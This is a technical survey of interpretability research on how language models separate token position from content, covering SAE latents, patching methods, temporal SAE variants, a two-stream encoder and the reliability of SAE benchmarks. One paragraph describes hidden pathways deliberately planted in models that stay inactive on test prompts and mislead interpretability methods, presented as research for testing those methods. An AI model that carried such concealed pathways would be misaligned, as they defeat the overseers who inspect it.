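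Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost orthogonal subspaces. The first quantity comes from position and the second from content, and the model keeps them separate until it compares them. Because the subspaces are almost orthogonal, adding the two vectors lets a flat boundary separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary identified newlines with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

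The computation of the count is less separate from content. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the newline prediction. Heads that normally attend to the previous newline attended partly to "@@" instead. In files that list changes to code, "@@" marks a place from which counting might restart. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or delimiters.

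### What a list of features leaves out

Ten latents describe the count accurately, but they make the model's computation look more complicated than it is. If line width also had ten latents, describing each boundary head would require a table of 100 interactions between the two groups. On the curve, the head performs a single rotation that lines up each count with a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden a complexity tax. A list of latents also doesn't show that the ones for 35–55 and 45–65 are neighbours, a concern Chughtai and Lau raised about the position latents at GPT-2's input.

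Several latents can also split the same position range between them. Dictionaries of different sizes learned similar ranges, which suggests that the ranges are not arbitrary, but three latents covered roughly the same stretch of 20 to 45 characters. One was active at all line widths, another mainly in wide texts, and the third mainly near the end of the line. The last two combine the character count with other information about the layout, so they are not pure position latents.

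The researchers still found the curve through the latents. Their first attempt, with only probes and patches, made little progress because they were looking for a single straight line and for a mixture of token position and line width that the model does not represent cleanly. Reading example texts was not enough either, because dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to newlines until the rewrapped prose showed what each one measured. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Pythia 410M. They also compared SAE position latents with automatically written descriptions of them and found cases where the descriptions failed.

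### Finding an object by its place in a list

A model can also use position to find content elsewhere in the text. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of seven boxes, followed by operations such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and asked what one box contained. A shortened pair of their inputs shows how they isolated position:

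| | Boxes described | Operations | Contents of Box 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | apple in 1, jade in 2 | map into 3, photo into 1 | apple, photo |
| Counterfactual | cake in 3, orange in 1 | pear into 1, pin into 3 | orange, pear |

In the counterfactual, the right answers are the second object described and the first object put. Patching the last token's activation from the counterfactual into the original should make the model answer "orange" or "pear" if the activation carries the objects themselves. If it carries only their places in the text, the model should answer "jade" or "map", the objects at those places in the original. Patches in the middle layers moved the model towards "jade" and "map".

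To find the directions responsible, Tang and colleagues computed principal components from 500 activations on texts without any operations. They then trained a mask to select as few components as possible while still producing the positional answer. Patching only those components worked nearly as well as patching the whole vector. A mask trained on described objects worked just as well for objects added by a "put" operation, and vice versa. The selected subspaces overlapped strongly around layers 15 to 25. The two operations thus pass positional information through functionally equivalent subspaces, although some of the attention heads that supply it differ. The researchers found similar results in Gemma 2 2B.

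They also trained masks to transfer the objects themselves, so that the target answers became "orange" and "pear". The subspaces for described and added objects again overlapped, this time around layers 30 to 40. Position and content are therefore partly separated by depth, because the last token receives a place in the text first and the object found there later. However, this comparison is between operations, so it doesn't measure how much the position directions overlap with the object directions, which one would need to know to delete one and keep the other. CodeLlama also rarely listed both objects correctly, so the patching results concern the first object it named, in cases where that object was correct.

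### How well SAE latents isolate a place

Mueller and colleagues compared SAE latents with other units on a similar task. Each question had four options, and the counterfactual changed both the position of the right answer and the letters labelling the options. They swapped either the position or the letter, using DAS or a learned mask over individual coordinates (neurons), principal components or SAE latents. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer at each method's best layer.

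| Units swapped | Gemma 2 2B: place | Gemma 2 2B: letter | Llama 3.1 8B: place | Llama 3.1 8B: letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 93 | 97 | 91 | 100 |
| Neurons | 84 | 99 | 73 | 100 |
| Principal components | 81 | 96 | 74 | 99 |
| SAE latents | 65 | 90 | 65 | 99 |
| Whole vector | 77 | 100 | 68 | 100 |

SAE latents transferred the letter well, but when each type of unit was compared at its best layer, they were the worst at transferring the place, behind even the whole vector. The whole vector can do well there because at some depths it holds the place but not yet the letter. Averaged over layers, it did worse than the SAE latents (44% against 51% for place in Gemma) because in many layers it transferred the place and the letter together.

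This is some of the most direct evidence against relying on SAE latents for position, but it has limits. There were only about 100 training examples, and the mask had to choose from a far longer list for SAE latents than for neurons. On a larger set of science questions, SAE latents again scored lowest, reaching 70% in Gemma and 67% in Llama at their best layer. Directions may also be the wrong units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions substantially improved results on this part of the benchmark.

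GPT-2's attention heads partly separate position from token identity. The test sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, so the model should continue with "Mary". Mueller and colleagues studied four heads that make the model less likely to repeat "John", and found that three best matched the name's position and one best matched the name itself. Selecting directions within the heads gave better results than swapping whole heads.

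### Order of mention against content

Patching an ordinal position works well in short lists, which had led several groups to conclude that models retrieve items mainly by their place. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this against two alternatives with lists of up to 20 items. One of their original texts says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The counterfactual says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. After a patch at the last token, each hypothesis predicts a different answer:

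| What the patched activation carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The place of the queried pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

With 20 pairs or triples, position was the main influence on the answer only at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the other answers were items near the predicted position, so the model evidently still used position, but only approximately. The names and pointers were much more precise signals. This pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

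The researchers then predicted the model's full distribution over possible answers by adding the three signals in a formula that represented place as a bell curve. The formula scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only the exact place scored 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by treating all items as equally likely. Replacing the bell curve with an exact place in the combined formula lowered its score to about 0.85, and removing place lowered it to about 0.67. Even a perfect intervention on place alone would therefore miss much of how these models find an item.

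The result that supports the pointer hypothesis would also occur if the activation already contained the answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this with a counterfactual whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original. When they patched the same layer as before, the model did not answer "cod", so the activation carried something that the model still had to look up. When they patched one layer later, the model did answer "cod", so the answer itself had arrived by then. The same control would show whether a supposed position patch carries content.

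*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) makes a stronger case for order. It models the last token's activation as a sum, $c_C + a_p$, in which $c_C$ depends on the context and $a_p$ on the relevant fact's position among the facts mentioned. Adding the average "ordinal vector" for a given position should then make the model answer from the fact at that position in a new context. If positions in the middle of a long list are as blurred as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, such a vector should work best for short lists and for facts near either end.

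Activations can also form distinct groups by position when the text doesn't change. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector for some concept to the activation of one of ten tokens and asked the model which token they had altered. They then sorted the activations at the end of the prompt into clusters without using any labels. In three models, the match between clusters and positions, which would be 10% by chance, rose sharply from one layer to the next. In the later layer, the outputs of one or two attention heads formed clear clusters by position, while those of the other heads largely overlapped. Because the concepts varied, the clusters reflect something other than the added content. They may not represent position itself, because just before the model answers, a cluster for the sixth token could also be a cluster for the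 answer the model is about to give.

### When a patch works for the wrong reason

The simplest control for content is a counterfactual with the same positions and different content. In the box example, this would mean replacing every object but keeping the order. Patching the position subspace should then have no effect, and any shift towards the new objects would show that the subspace carries content. Conversely, swapping the content subspace between texts that differ only in order tests whether that subspace carries position.

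Even a patch that passes could change the output through a route the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how. Suppose one coordinate is −1 for early tokens and +1 for late ones, but later layers ignore it. A second coordinate is always 0, although later layers would respond if it changed. Patching an early token from a late one along the diagonal between these two coordinates turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0. The diagonal therefore looks like a position direction the model uses, even though later layers ignore the first coordinate and the second doesn't vary with position. Patching each coordinate separately would reveal the error, because neither patch would change the output.

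Methods that learn directions from the output are especially likely to find such routes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and because Liu and Chen had planted them, they knew exactly which interventions depended on them. On a pronoun task, when the pathways drove units outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes came mostly from the planted pathways. Checking whether the patched activations looked unusual did not help identify these successes, because their activations tended to be closer to normal than those of genuine successes.

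Liu and Chen got better results from a check further downstream. They repeated each intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Ranking successful interventions by this loss placed those that used the wrong mechanism above genuine ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00, but the check was unreliable when the planted pathway kept each neuron within its normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions failed the check. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% failed on a grammar task when they barred DAS from the directions known to carry the signal. None of these tasks involved position, but the same check could show how much of DAS's advantage over SAE latents in transferring a position comes from the model's own mechanism.

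## Methods and models designed to keep position and content apart

Standard SAEs separate position from content only as a by-product of sparse reconstruction, so several groups have tried to build in more structure. Some changed the SAE to take token order into account. Another group changed the language model itself, giving position its own vector that the model never adds to the content. The modified SAEs are easier to apply than a new language model because they work on existing models, but they aim to separate slow signals from fast ones rather than position from content.

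### A predictable part and a remainder

Lubana and colleagues proposed Temporal Feature Analysis because standard SAEs treat the codes of different tokens as independent. The method splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens can account for and a part that is new. For the activation $x_t$ of token $t$, with a dictionary matrix $D$ whose columns are the atoms, it works as follows:

1. Compute a code for this token and every earlier one by multiplying the activation by $D^\top$ and setting negative values to zero.
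2. Use an attention layer to compare the current token's code with the earlier codes and combine the earlier ones into a weighted sum. This gives the predictable code $z_p$.
3. Subtract the predictable part $D z_p$ from the activation, and encode the remainder with a TopK or BatchTopK SAE. This gives the novel code $z_n$.
4. Reconstruct the activation as $D(z_p + z_n)$.

Training minimises reconstruction error and constrains only the novel code to be sparse. "Predictable" is a slightly misleading name because the current token supplies the attention layer's query. The predictable part is what the layer can assemble from earlier tokens using that query, which may be more than could be forecast without seeing the current token.

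On Gemma 2 2B, Temporal Feature Analysis reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard SAE, BatchTopK. Its normalised error was 0.139 on stories, 0.139 on web text and 0.152 on code, against 0.152, 0.139 and 0.149 for BatchTopK. This match may depend on the amount of training, however. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained both kinds on the same 500 million tokens, half of what Lubana and colleagues had used. Temporal Feature Analysis then explained 62% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, against 73% for BatchTopK. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figures were 91% and 94%. The larger method may need more data, since its attention layer alone had about 1.07 billion parameters, while the whole standard SAE for Gemma had 75 million. Its full code for Gemma also had about 3,700 nonzero entries per token instead of 20, which makes it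 much harder to read.

To find out what the two parts contain, Lubana and colleagues split the activations of each text into slow and fast components. They treated each coordinate as a signal that varies along the text, decomposed it into waves, and chose a cut-off frequency that left about half of the energy on each side. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each component with the pattern in each code, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

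| Code | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The method clearly sorts signals by speed, while standard SAEs mix them, with a bias towards the fast ones. In 50 synthetic stories with sudden changes of event, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens came from the same event.

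The predictable part makes up 74 to 81% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11 to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explains about 65%. A vector shared by all tokens would produce this pattern, because it adds length but no variance. Some of the predictable part may therefore be the global mean, which is neither position nor content.

The division also depends on the layer. It worked in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, but in a late layer of Llama the novel part came to account for most of the reconstruction during training. Lubana and colleagues suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer needed for predicting the next token.

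### Grouping latents by how long they stay active

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the usual encoder and decoder but divided the latents into two groups before training. The first 20% are high-level latents, which have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves. The other 80% are low-level latents, which fill in what is missing. An extra loss term pushes the high-level codes of neighbouring tokens to be similar. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, it is

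$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\bigl(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\bigr)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\bigl(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\bigr)},$$

plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens swapped. Here $z_t^{(i)}$ is the high-level code of the later token in pair $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The loss is low when a token's code resembles that of its own predecessor more than those of the other predecessors in the batch. Without the comparison to other pairs, the SAE could satisfy the objective by giving every token the same code.

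The constraint reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. In Gemma 2 2B, the temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, compared with 76% for a BatchTopK SAE. Bhalla and colleagues then trained probes on the latents to predict the subject of an exam question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal SAE did considerably better than standard SAEs on the first two tasks and about equally well on part of speech.

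The two groups are not cleanly separated, though, since information about parts of speech was spread equally between them. The contents of the high-level group also depend on which tokens the loss compares. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random token up to about 25 positions earlier, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, while accuracy at identifying part of speech fell by 0.10. Luo and colleagues trained their own temporal SAEs and found that the high-level latents changed more smoothly than the low-level ones in Gemma, as intended, but less smoothly in Pythia.

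Persistent SAEs, which Luo and colleagues introduced in July 2026, don't need groups. Each latent $j$ has an ordinary sparse activation $a_j$ and a running state $h_j$:

$$h_j(t) = a_j(t) + \lambda_j\,\bigl[h_j(t-1) - a_j(t)\bigr].$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. Training sets $\lambda_j$, the fraction of latent $j$'s state that carries over to the next token. A latent with $\lambda_j$ near 0 responds only to the current token, while one with $\lambda_j = 0.9$ keeps about a third of its state after ten tokens.

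Most latents were fast. In Pythia-160M, the median $\lambda_j$ was about 0.13, so the typical latent keeps less than 2% of its state after two tokens. The slow ones mostly tracked subject matter. In Gemma, a probe that used only the slowest 1% of latents identified the current subject with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1% and 0.83 for all latents. The method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs, explaining 73% of the variance in Gemma. The decoder had about 560 nonzero states available, but it still explained 69% when limited to the 20 largest, compared with 72% for BatchTopK under the same limit.

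The running state can depend on position even when the model's activations do not, because Luo and colleagues reset all states to zero at the start of each sequence. If a latent's sparse activation stays at a constant value $a$, its state after $t$ tokens is $a(1-\lambda_j^t)$. For a Gemma latent that responds to cosmology and has $\lambda_j = 0.918$, the state would reach half of its final value after 8 tokens and 90% after 27. Calculating the position share of these states would therefore require excluding the beginning of each sequence.

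### Where a slow–fast split puts position

Slow and fast would correspond to position and content only if one of them always changed slowly and the other always changed quickly. Neither does. A document's topic is content and may stay the same for thousands of tokens, while the identity of the current word is content and changes almost every time. A token's index changes at every step, yet the model's representation of it can change very slowly. GPT-2's position vectors make about two turns over 1,024 positions, or one turn in roughly 500 tokens. Lubana and colleagues put their cut-off at a tenth of the highest frequency that a sequence of tokens can carry, which is one cycle in 20 tokens. By that standard, a few typical signals would be sorted as follows:

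| Signal | Kind | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the document | content | slow |
| Identity of the current word | content | fast |
| Smooth curve for the token's index | absolute position | slow |
| Latent that fires at a single index | absolute position | fast |
| Progress through sentences of 12 tokens | structural position | mostly fast |

Temporal Feature Analysis would probably put a smooth position curve in the same component as the topic, because both can be predicted from earlier tokens. If 512 positions lie evenly around a circle, the previous token's position vector differs from the current one by only about 1% of its length. Copying the previous vector therefore approximates the current one well, without using the position index.

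The loss that Bhalla and colleagues used may even reward position latents in the high-level group. They shuffled the pairs, so a batch contains tokens from many indices. A latent that is active around index 40 has nearly the same activation on two neighbouring tokens and is off for most other pairs, which is the pattern the loss rewards. Taking all the pairs in a batch from the same index would remove this incentive.

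A slow–fast split does not separate a word from its structural position when a single latent encodes both. Bhalla and colleagues cite a latent for "The" at the start of sentences as an example of the shallow features that standard SAEs learn. Luo and colleagues list a similar latent for sentence-initial "In", whose $\lambda_j$ is practically zero. Both latents combine a token's identity with its place in the sentence, and both count as fast.

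None of the three groups directly measured how strongly latents depend on token index in their main experiments. Bhalla and colleagues tested for topic, source question and part of speech, and Luo and colleagues tested for subject and part of speech. Lubana and colleagues came closest. They mapped codes from the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chat conversations in two dimensions and coloured them by position. Only the predictable codes formed a smooth gradient from early to late tokens, and they also separated the user's words from the assistant's. Most of the conversations had just one turn within those 350 tokens, with the user's words before the assistant's, so part of the apparent gradient could come from who is speaking.

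A control experiment by Luo and colleagues provides indirect evidence about position. They measured how long the signal along a standard SAE latent's atom stays elevated after the latent fires, both in natural documents and in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. The median signal was still clearly elevated after 512 tokens in natural documents, but returned to baseline well before that in the mixed sequences. A signal that depended only on index would have lasted equally long in both, because mixing sentences doesn't change the indices. For the typical latent, long persistence therefore comes from the document's content. A small number of position latents could still behave differently without affecting the median.

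### Subtracting position or shifting it

A simpler idea is to subtract the position vector from each activation before training an SAE. The SAE would learn to reconstruct $h_{c,t} - \mathrm{pos}_t$, with $\mathrm{pos}_t$ taken from the averages in the four-part decomposition and added back afterwards. This is equivalent to giving the SAE a separate bias for every index. Unlike projection, subtraction shifts all activations at a given index by the same vector, so it preserves the differences between texts at that index and doesn't require near-orthogonality.

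At GPT-2's input, subtraction would remove nearly all positional information, leaving the token embedding plus a constant. In later layers it would remove only the part of position that is the same in every text. In the earlier example with two texts and two positions, the position effects were −2 and +2. Subtracting them gives:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text A, before | 1 | 3 |
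| Text B, before | 5 | 11 |
| Text A, after | 3 | 1 |
| Text B, after | 7 | 9 |
| Average, after | 5 | 5 |

The averages are now equal, but moving to position 2 still changes the value by −2 in text A and by +2 in text B. An SAE latent can turn this difference back into an average effect of position. For example, a latent that fires only above 8 has activations of 0 and 0 at position 1 but 0 and 1 at position 2, so position explains a third of its variance. Subtraction also leaves structural position in place and removes any content that regularly occurs at a certain index, such as a title at the start.

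The other proposal is to vary the index at which a text begins. A text of 100 tokens could use positions 0 to 99 in one run and 300 to 399 in another. In a model with learned position embeddings, this would make the first word of a letter appear at many indices, so an SAE would be less likely to learn a joint latent for the word and its index. It would also expose an SAE trained on short texts to all of GPT-2's position vectors, which might have prevented the failure beyond 128 tokens that Chughtai and Lau observed. However, the activations would still contain position vectors, so the SAE would still need latents for them. GPT-2 was also not trained on texts that begin at index 300, so its later layers might respond abnormally.

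In rotary models, shifting all indices by the same amount has no effect, because position affects attention scores only through the offset between two tokens. An experimenter would instead have to change how much text precedes a given word, by putting other text in front or cutting documents at random points.

Researchers have also used both ideas outside SAE training. Lubana and colleagues subtracted the average activation at the positions under study before measuring how well earlier tokens account for the current activation. They found that 500 earlier tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance between texts. Because this variance is measured across different texts at the same index, the figure mostly reflects predictable content, not the average position vector. Random offsets have been used to train a model with separate vectors for position and content.

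### An encoder with two streams

In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (May 2026), Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski built an encoder that, like BERT, fills in masked words. Each token has a position vector of 48 numbers and a content vector of 720, each with its own residual stream. They based this split on Song and Zhong's finding that position occupies few dimensions.

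An attention head computes its score for tokens $i$ and $j$ as

$$\frac{q_i^{\text{con}} \cdot k_j^{\text{con}} + q_i^{\text{pos}} \cdot k_j^{\text{pos}}}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{i-j},$$

where the queries and keys marked "con" come from the content stream, those marked "pos" come from the position stream, $d$ is their length, and $b_{i-j}$ is a learned relative bias like T5's. (Special tokens at the start and end of the text follow slightly different rules.) The two mixed terms in GPT-2's scores are absent. The head then applies the same attention weights to both streams and keeps the results apart. Only the feed-forward part reads both vectors together, and it writes a separate update to each. The final prediction of the masked word uses the content stream alone.

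Lequeu and colleagues gave each text a random starting index during training to weaken the link between words and positions. The model has only 512 positions, so a text that fills all of them must start at the first.

The position table became simple. Two principal components, both slow waves, captured 94.1% of its variance, compared with 23.4% in a baseline that added learned position embeddings to the content. The smaller size of the separate table cannot explain this difference, since two components of random vectors in 48 dimensions would capture only about 4% of the variance.

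However, the relative bias could also explain this simplicity. The separate-stream model can use the bias to tell neighbouring tokens apart and needs its position vectors only for larger distances. The baseline had no such bias, so its position vectors had to serve both purposes. Lequeu and colleagues acknowledge that the simplicity may depend on the model having access to relative position. Isolating the effect of separating the streams would require a single-stream baseline with both absolute embeddings and a relative bias.

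The attention heads specialised as well. The researchers removed each term of the score in turn and measured the average change in attention weights over 500 documents. Of the 36 heads, 9 relied mainly on matching content, and the position stream strongly affected the other 27. No head relied mainly on the relative bias, which mostly supported the content heads, for example by stopping a token from attending to itself.

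On standard benchmarks, the model performed about as well as the best baselines:

| Benchmark | Absolute | Relative | Rotary | Separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (language understanding) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| MTEB (text embeddings) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| SQuAD (question answering, F1) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The researchers also trained probes for 65 linguistic phenomena on each model's vectors. The separate-stream model scored highest on 30 of them and tied for highest on another 12. Its largest gain was in judging the order of sentences, where it scored 0.89 and the baselines scored between 0.63 and 0.72. The published scores of the absolute and relative baselines are identical for all 65 phenomena, which suggests a mistake in one of the two columns. The comparison with rotary models is more reliable. The separate-stream model had the higher average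 in four of five fields, even against a rotary model with the same total of 768 dimensions, and was behind only on word forms.

### What passes between the streams

Separate vectors did not keep position and content fully apart. When Lequeu and colleagues plotted the position vectors of a long document, tokens from the same sentence formed clusters that became more distinct from layer to layer. A sentence boundary depends on which tokens are punctuation marks, so the position vectors must have received information about content.

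The sentence clusters did not appear in a second version of the model, in which each stream had its own feed-forward part that could not read the other stream. Content could still influence the position stream indirectly in this version, through the shared attention weights. The model therefore uses the feed-forward connection between the streams, when it has one, to turn a plain index into a description of document structure.

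Positional information also reached the content stream. Lequeu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict three kinds of position from each stream. The table gives the range of $R^2$ over the first five of the six layers:

| What the probe predicts | From the position stream | From the content stream |
|---|---|---|
| Index in the text | 0.89–0.99 | 0.26–0.44 |
| Number of the sentence or line | 0.85–0.94 | 0.27–0.42 |
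| Progress through the sentence or line | 0.04–0.06 | 0.42–0.76 |

The content stream carries almost all of the information about how far a token is through its sentence. An SAE trained on that stream could therefore still learn latents for the beginnings and ends of sentences, like those that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma.

The middle row is weak evidence that the position stream encodes sentences. Sentence number rises with the index, so a probe given only the index would also do well. The scores for sentence number never exceed those for the index, and they fall slightly from layer to layer while the clusters in the plots become clearer. The plots and the version with separate feed-forward parts are better evidence.

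In another variant, Lequeu and colleagues let the final word prediction use both streams, and the position stream lost much of its positional information in the last layer. This result supports Song and Zhong's suggestion that GPT-2's position vectors shrink in the final layers because the model no longer needs position to predict a word, though the experiment used a different kind of model.

The results come from a small six-layer model trained on about 22 billion tokens, with texts of at most 512 tokens. It also had about 6% more parameters than most of the baselines, which used 720-dimensional vectors, so extra capacity could explain some of its advantage, except in the comparison with the larger rotary model.

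Lequeu and colleagues chose an encoder-only design because a model that attends in both directions cannot infer position from a causal mask. This choice matters most for language models such as GPT-2 or Llama, which use a causal mask. Haviv and colleagues found that such models can infer position from the mask, so their content stream could learn absolute position even without input from the position stream.

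## Checks on whether a reported position feature is real

The evidence for a position latent is usually a plot of its activation against token index and general quality scores for the SAE it came from. Most of those scores hardly depend on whether position and content are in separate latents, and some are nearly as high for partly random SAEs as for fully trained ones. A convincing case for a position latent therefore needs tests that vary position and content separately.

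### Reconstruction error

A low reconstruction error doesn't show that the SAE's atoms match the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200 in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. If the same holds in language models, an SAE is more likely to recover a signal for a wide band of positions than one for a single position.

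An SAE can score well on explained variance without preserving position. If position accounts for 1% of the variance, an SAE that discards it completely can still explain the other 99%. A better check is to average the reconstructions at each index and compare the averages with the model's own position vectors.

Including the first token can badly distort an SAE's explained-variance score. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, evaluated a released SAE for Gemma 2 2B that explained 86% of the variance when the first token was left out. With that token included, the score fell from 0.86 to −3.5, far worse than predicting the mean activation for every token. The SAE reconstructs the first token poorly, and its activation is so large that this error dominates the score.

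### Automated descriptions and random models

A language model can describe a latent from texts where the latent fires, and the description is scored on how well it predicts where else the latent fires. Unless the examples include each token's index, a pure position latent will seem to fire on unrelated words, so its description is likely to be vague or wrong. The description of a conjunctive latent can score well without mentioning position, as the bridge latent's label did.

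A high score is also not evidence that the model learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared.

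In trained models, the latents responded to more distinct tokens with each layer, but in the random copies most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. Random models therefore still pass on token identity, which an SAE can pick up and a language model can easily describe.

Chi and colleagues showed that the size of activations depends on token position even in an untrained model with a causal mask. A position latent that appears in both a trained model and a copy with random weights may therefore describe the activations correctly, but it would not show that training produced the signal. Heap and colleagues' measure of variety covers only token identities, so it cannot show how many position latents the random copies had.

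### Partly random SAEs and benchmark suites

Korznikov and colleagues also randomised the SAE instead of the model. In one version, each atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAEs, and scored 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

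The constraint still leaves room for learning, because an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to the starting one. Fixed random atoms explained only 58% of the variance and did clearly worse at editing, but at one sparsity level they matched trained atoms at identifying concepts from a single latent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this match to the number of latents, since among tens of thousands, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The same applies to position, so a researcher who picks the most position-dependent latent out of 70,000 should test it on new texts.

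SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs, combines several scores of this kind. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran its tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's random seed. The most reliable score, which uses simple classifiers on 113 datasets, averaged 0.800, and two SAEs had to differ by only about 0.01 for the difference to be reliable. Another score, which measures whether deleting a few latents damages only the intended classifier, averaged 0.094 at one common setting, where the required difference was 0.083. At a different setting, this score fell as the SAE trained longer.

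Chanin also compared four SAEs that differed in a single training choice. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and 4 of those measured reconstruction. A change meant to separate position from content might have an equally small effect on the scores. Chanin's example concepts, such as a text's language or a person's profession, are all content, so an SAE could score well on them even if many of its latents also depended on position.

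### Reference dictionaries with known labels

General benchmarks also leave open how good a score is possible. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, addressed this by building a reference dictionary from labelled data. They used the task about Mary and John with which Mueller and colleagues tested GPT-2's attention heads, where the model should give the name that appears only once. Each sentence has three labels: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The atom for a label is the average activation over all sentences with that label, minus the overall average. The model's activation is then approximately

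$$h \approx \bar h + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{other name}} + u_{\text{order}} .$$

The atom for order is therefore a kind of position vector, although it covers only two orders. To change the order, the researchers subtracted one order atom and added the other. In over 80% of cases, the model then made the same prediction as it did with a real activation from a sentence with the new label. The exception was edits to the repeated name, which were hard to assess.

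Edits using SAEs trained on the same kind of sentences could also change the order, but they had to alter more latents. With SAEs trained on general web text, edits often had to alter 32 or more latents to noticeably affect any of the labels. These SAEs did about as well as SAEs with fixed random atoms trained on the task sentences, while ordinary SAEs trained on those sentences did much better, so this test does distinguish learned atoms from random ones. The SAEs are from 2024 and the researchers did not tune them exhaustively, so newer ones might do better.

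The reference dictionary also showed why an SAE might have no latent for something the model uses. In one attention head that used both names, the SAEs learned many latents for one name and few for the other, whose atoms were slightly shorter. Weakening the stronger signal produced more latents for the weaker one. A strong content signal could likewise keep an SAE from learning position latents, so their absence is not evidence that the model has no position signal. The method's main limitation is that it requires knowing the relevant labels in advance.

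### Agreement between training runs

If a latent reflects a feature of the model, a second SAE should learn it too. *Dataset Sensitivity in Feature Matching*, the 2025 forum study that found waves in GPT-2's average activations, tested this for SAEs trained on layer 8. It counted a latent as matched if its atom had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some atom in the other SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the same threshold but also required each latent to have a unique partner and the encoder vectors to match.

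| Study | Model | Latents per SAE | What differed | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dataset Sensitivity* | GPT-2 small | 3,072 | Seed | 71–83% |
| *Dataset Sensitivity* | GPT-2 small | 12,288 | Seed | about 55% |
| *Dataset Sensitivity* | GPT-2 small | 12,288 | Dataset | 6–29% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Seed | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Seed | 30% |

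In both studies, agreement fell as the dictionaries grew. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had accurate descriptions, so a latent can be easy to interpret and still appear in only one run. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs.

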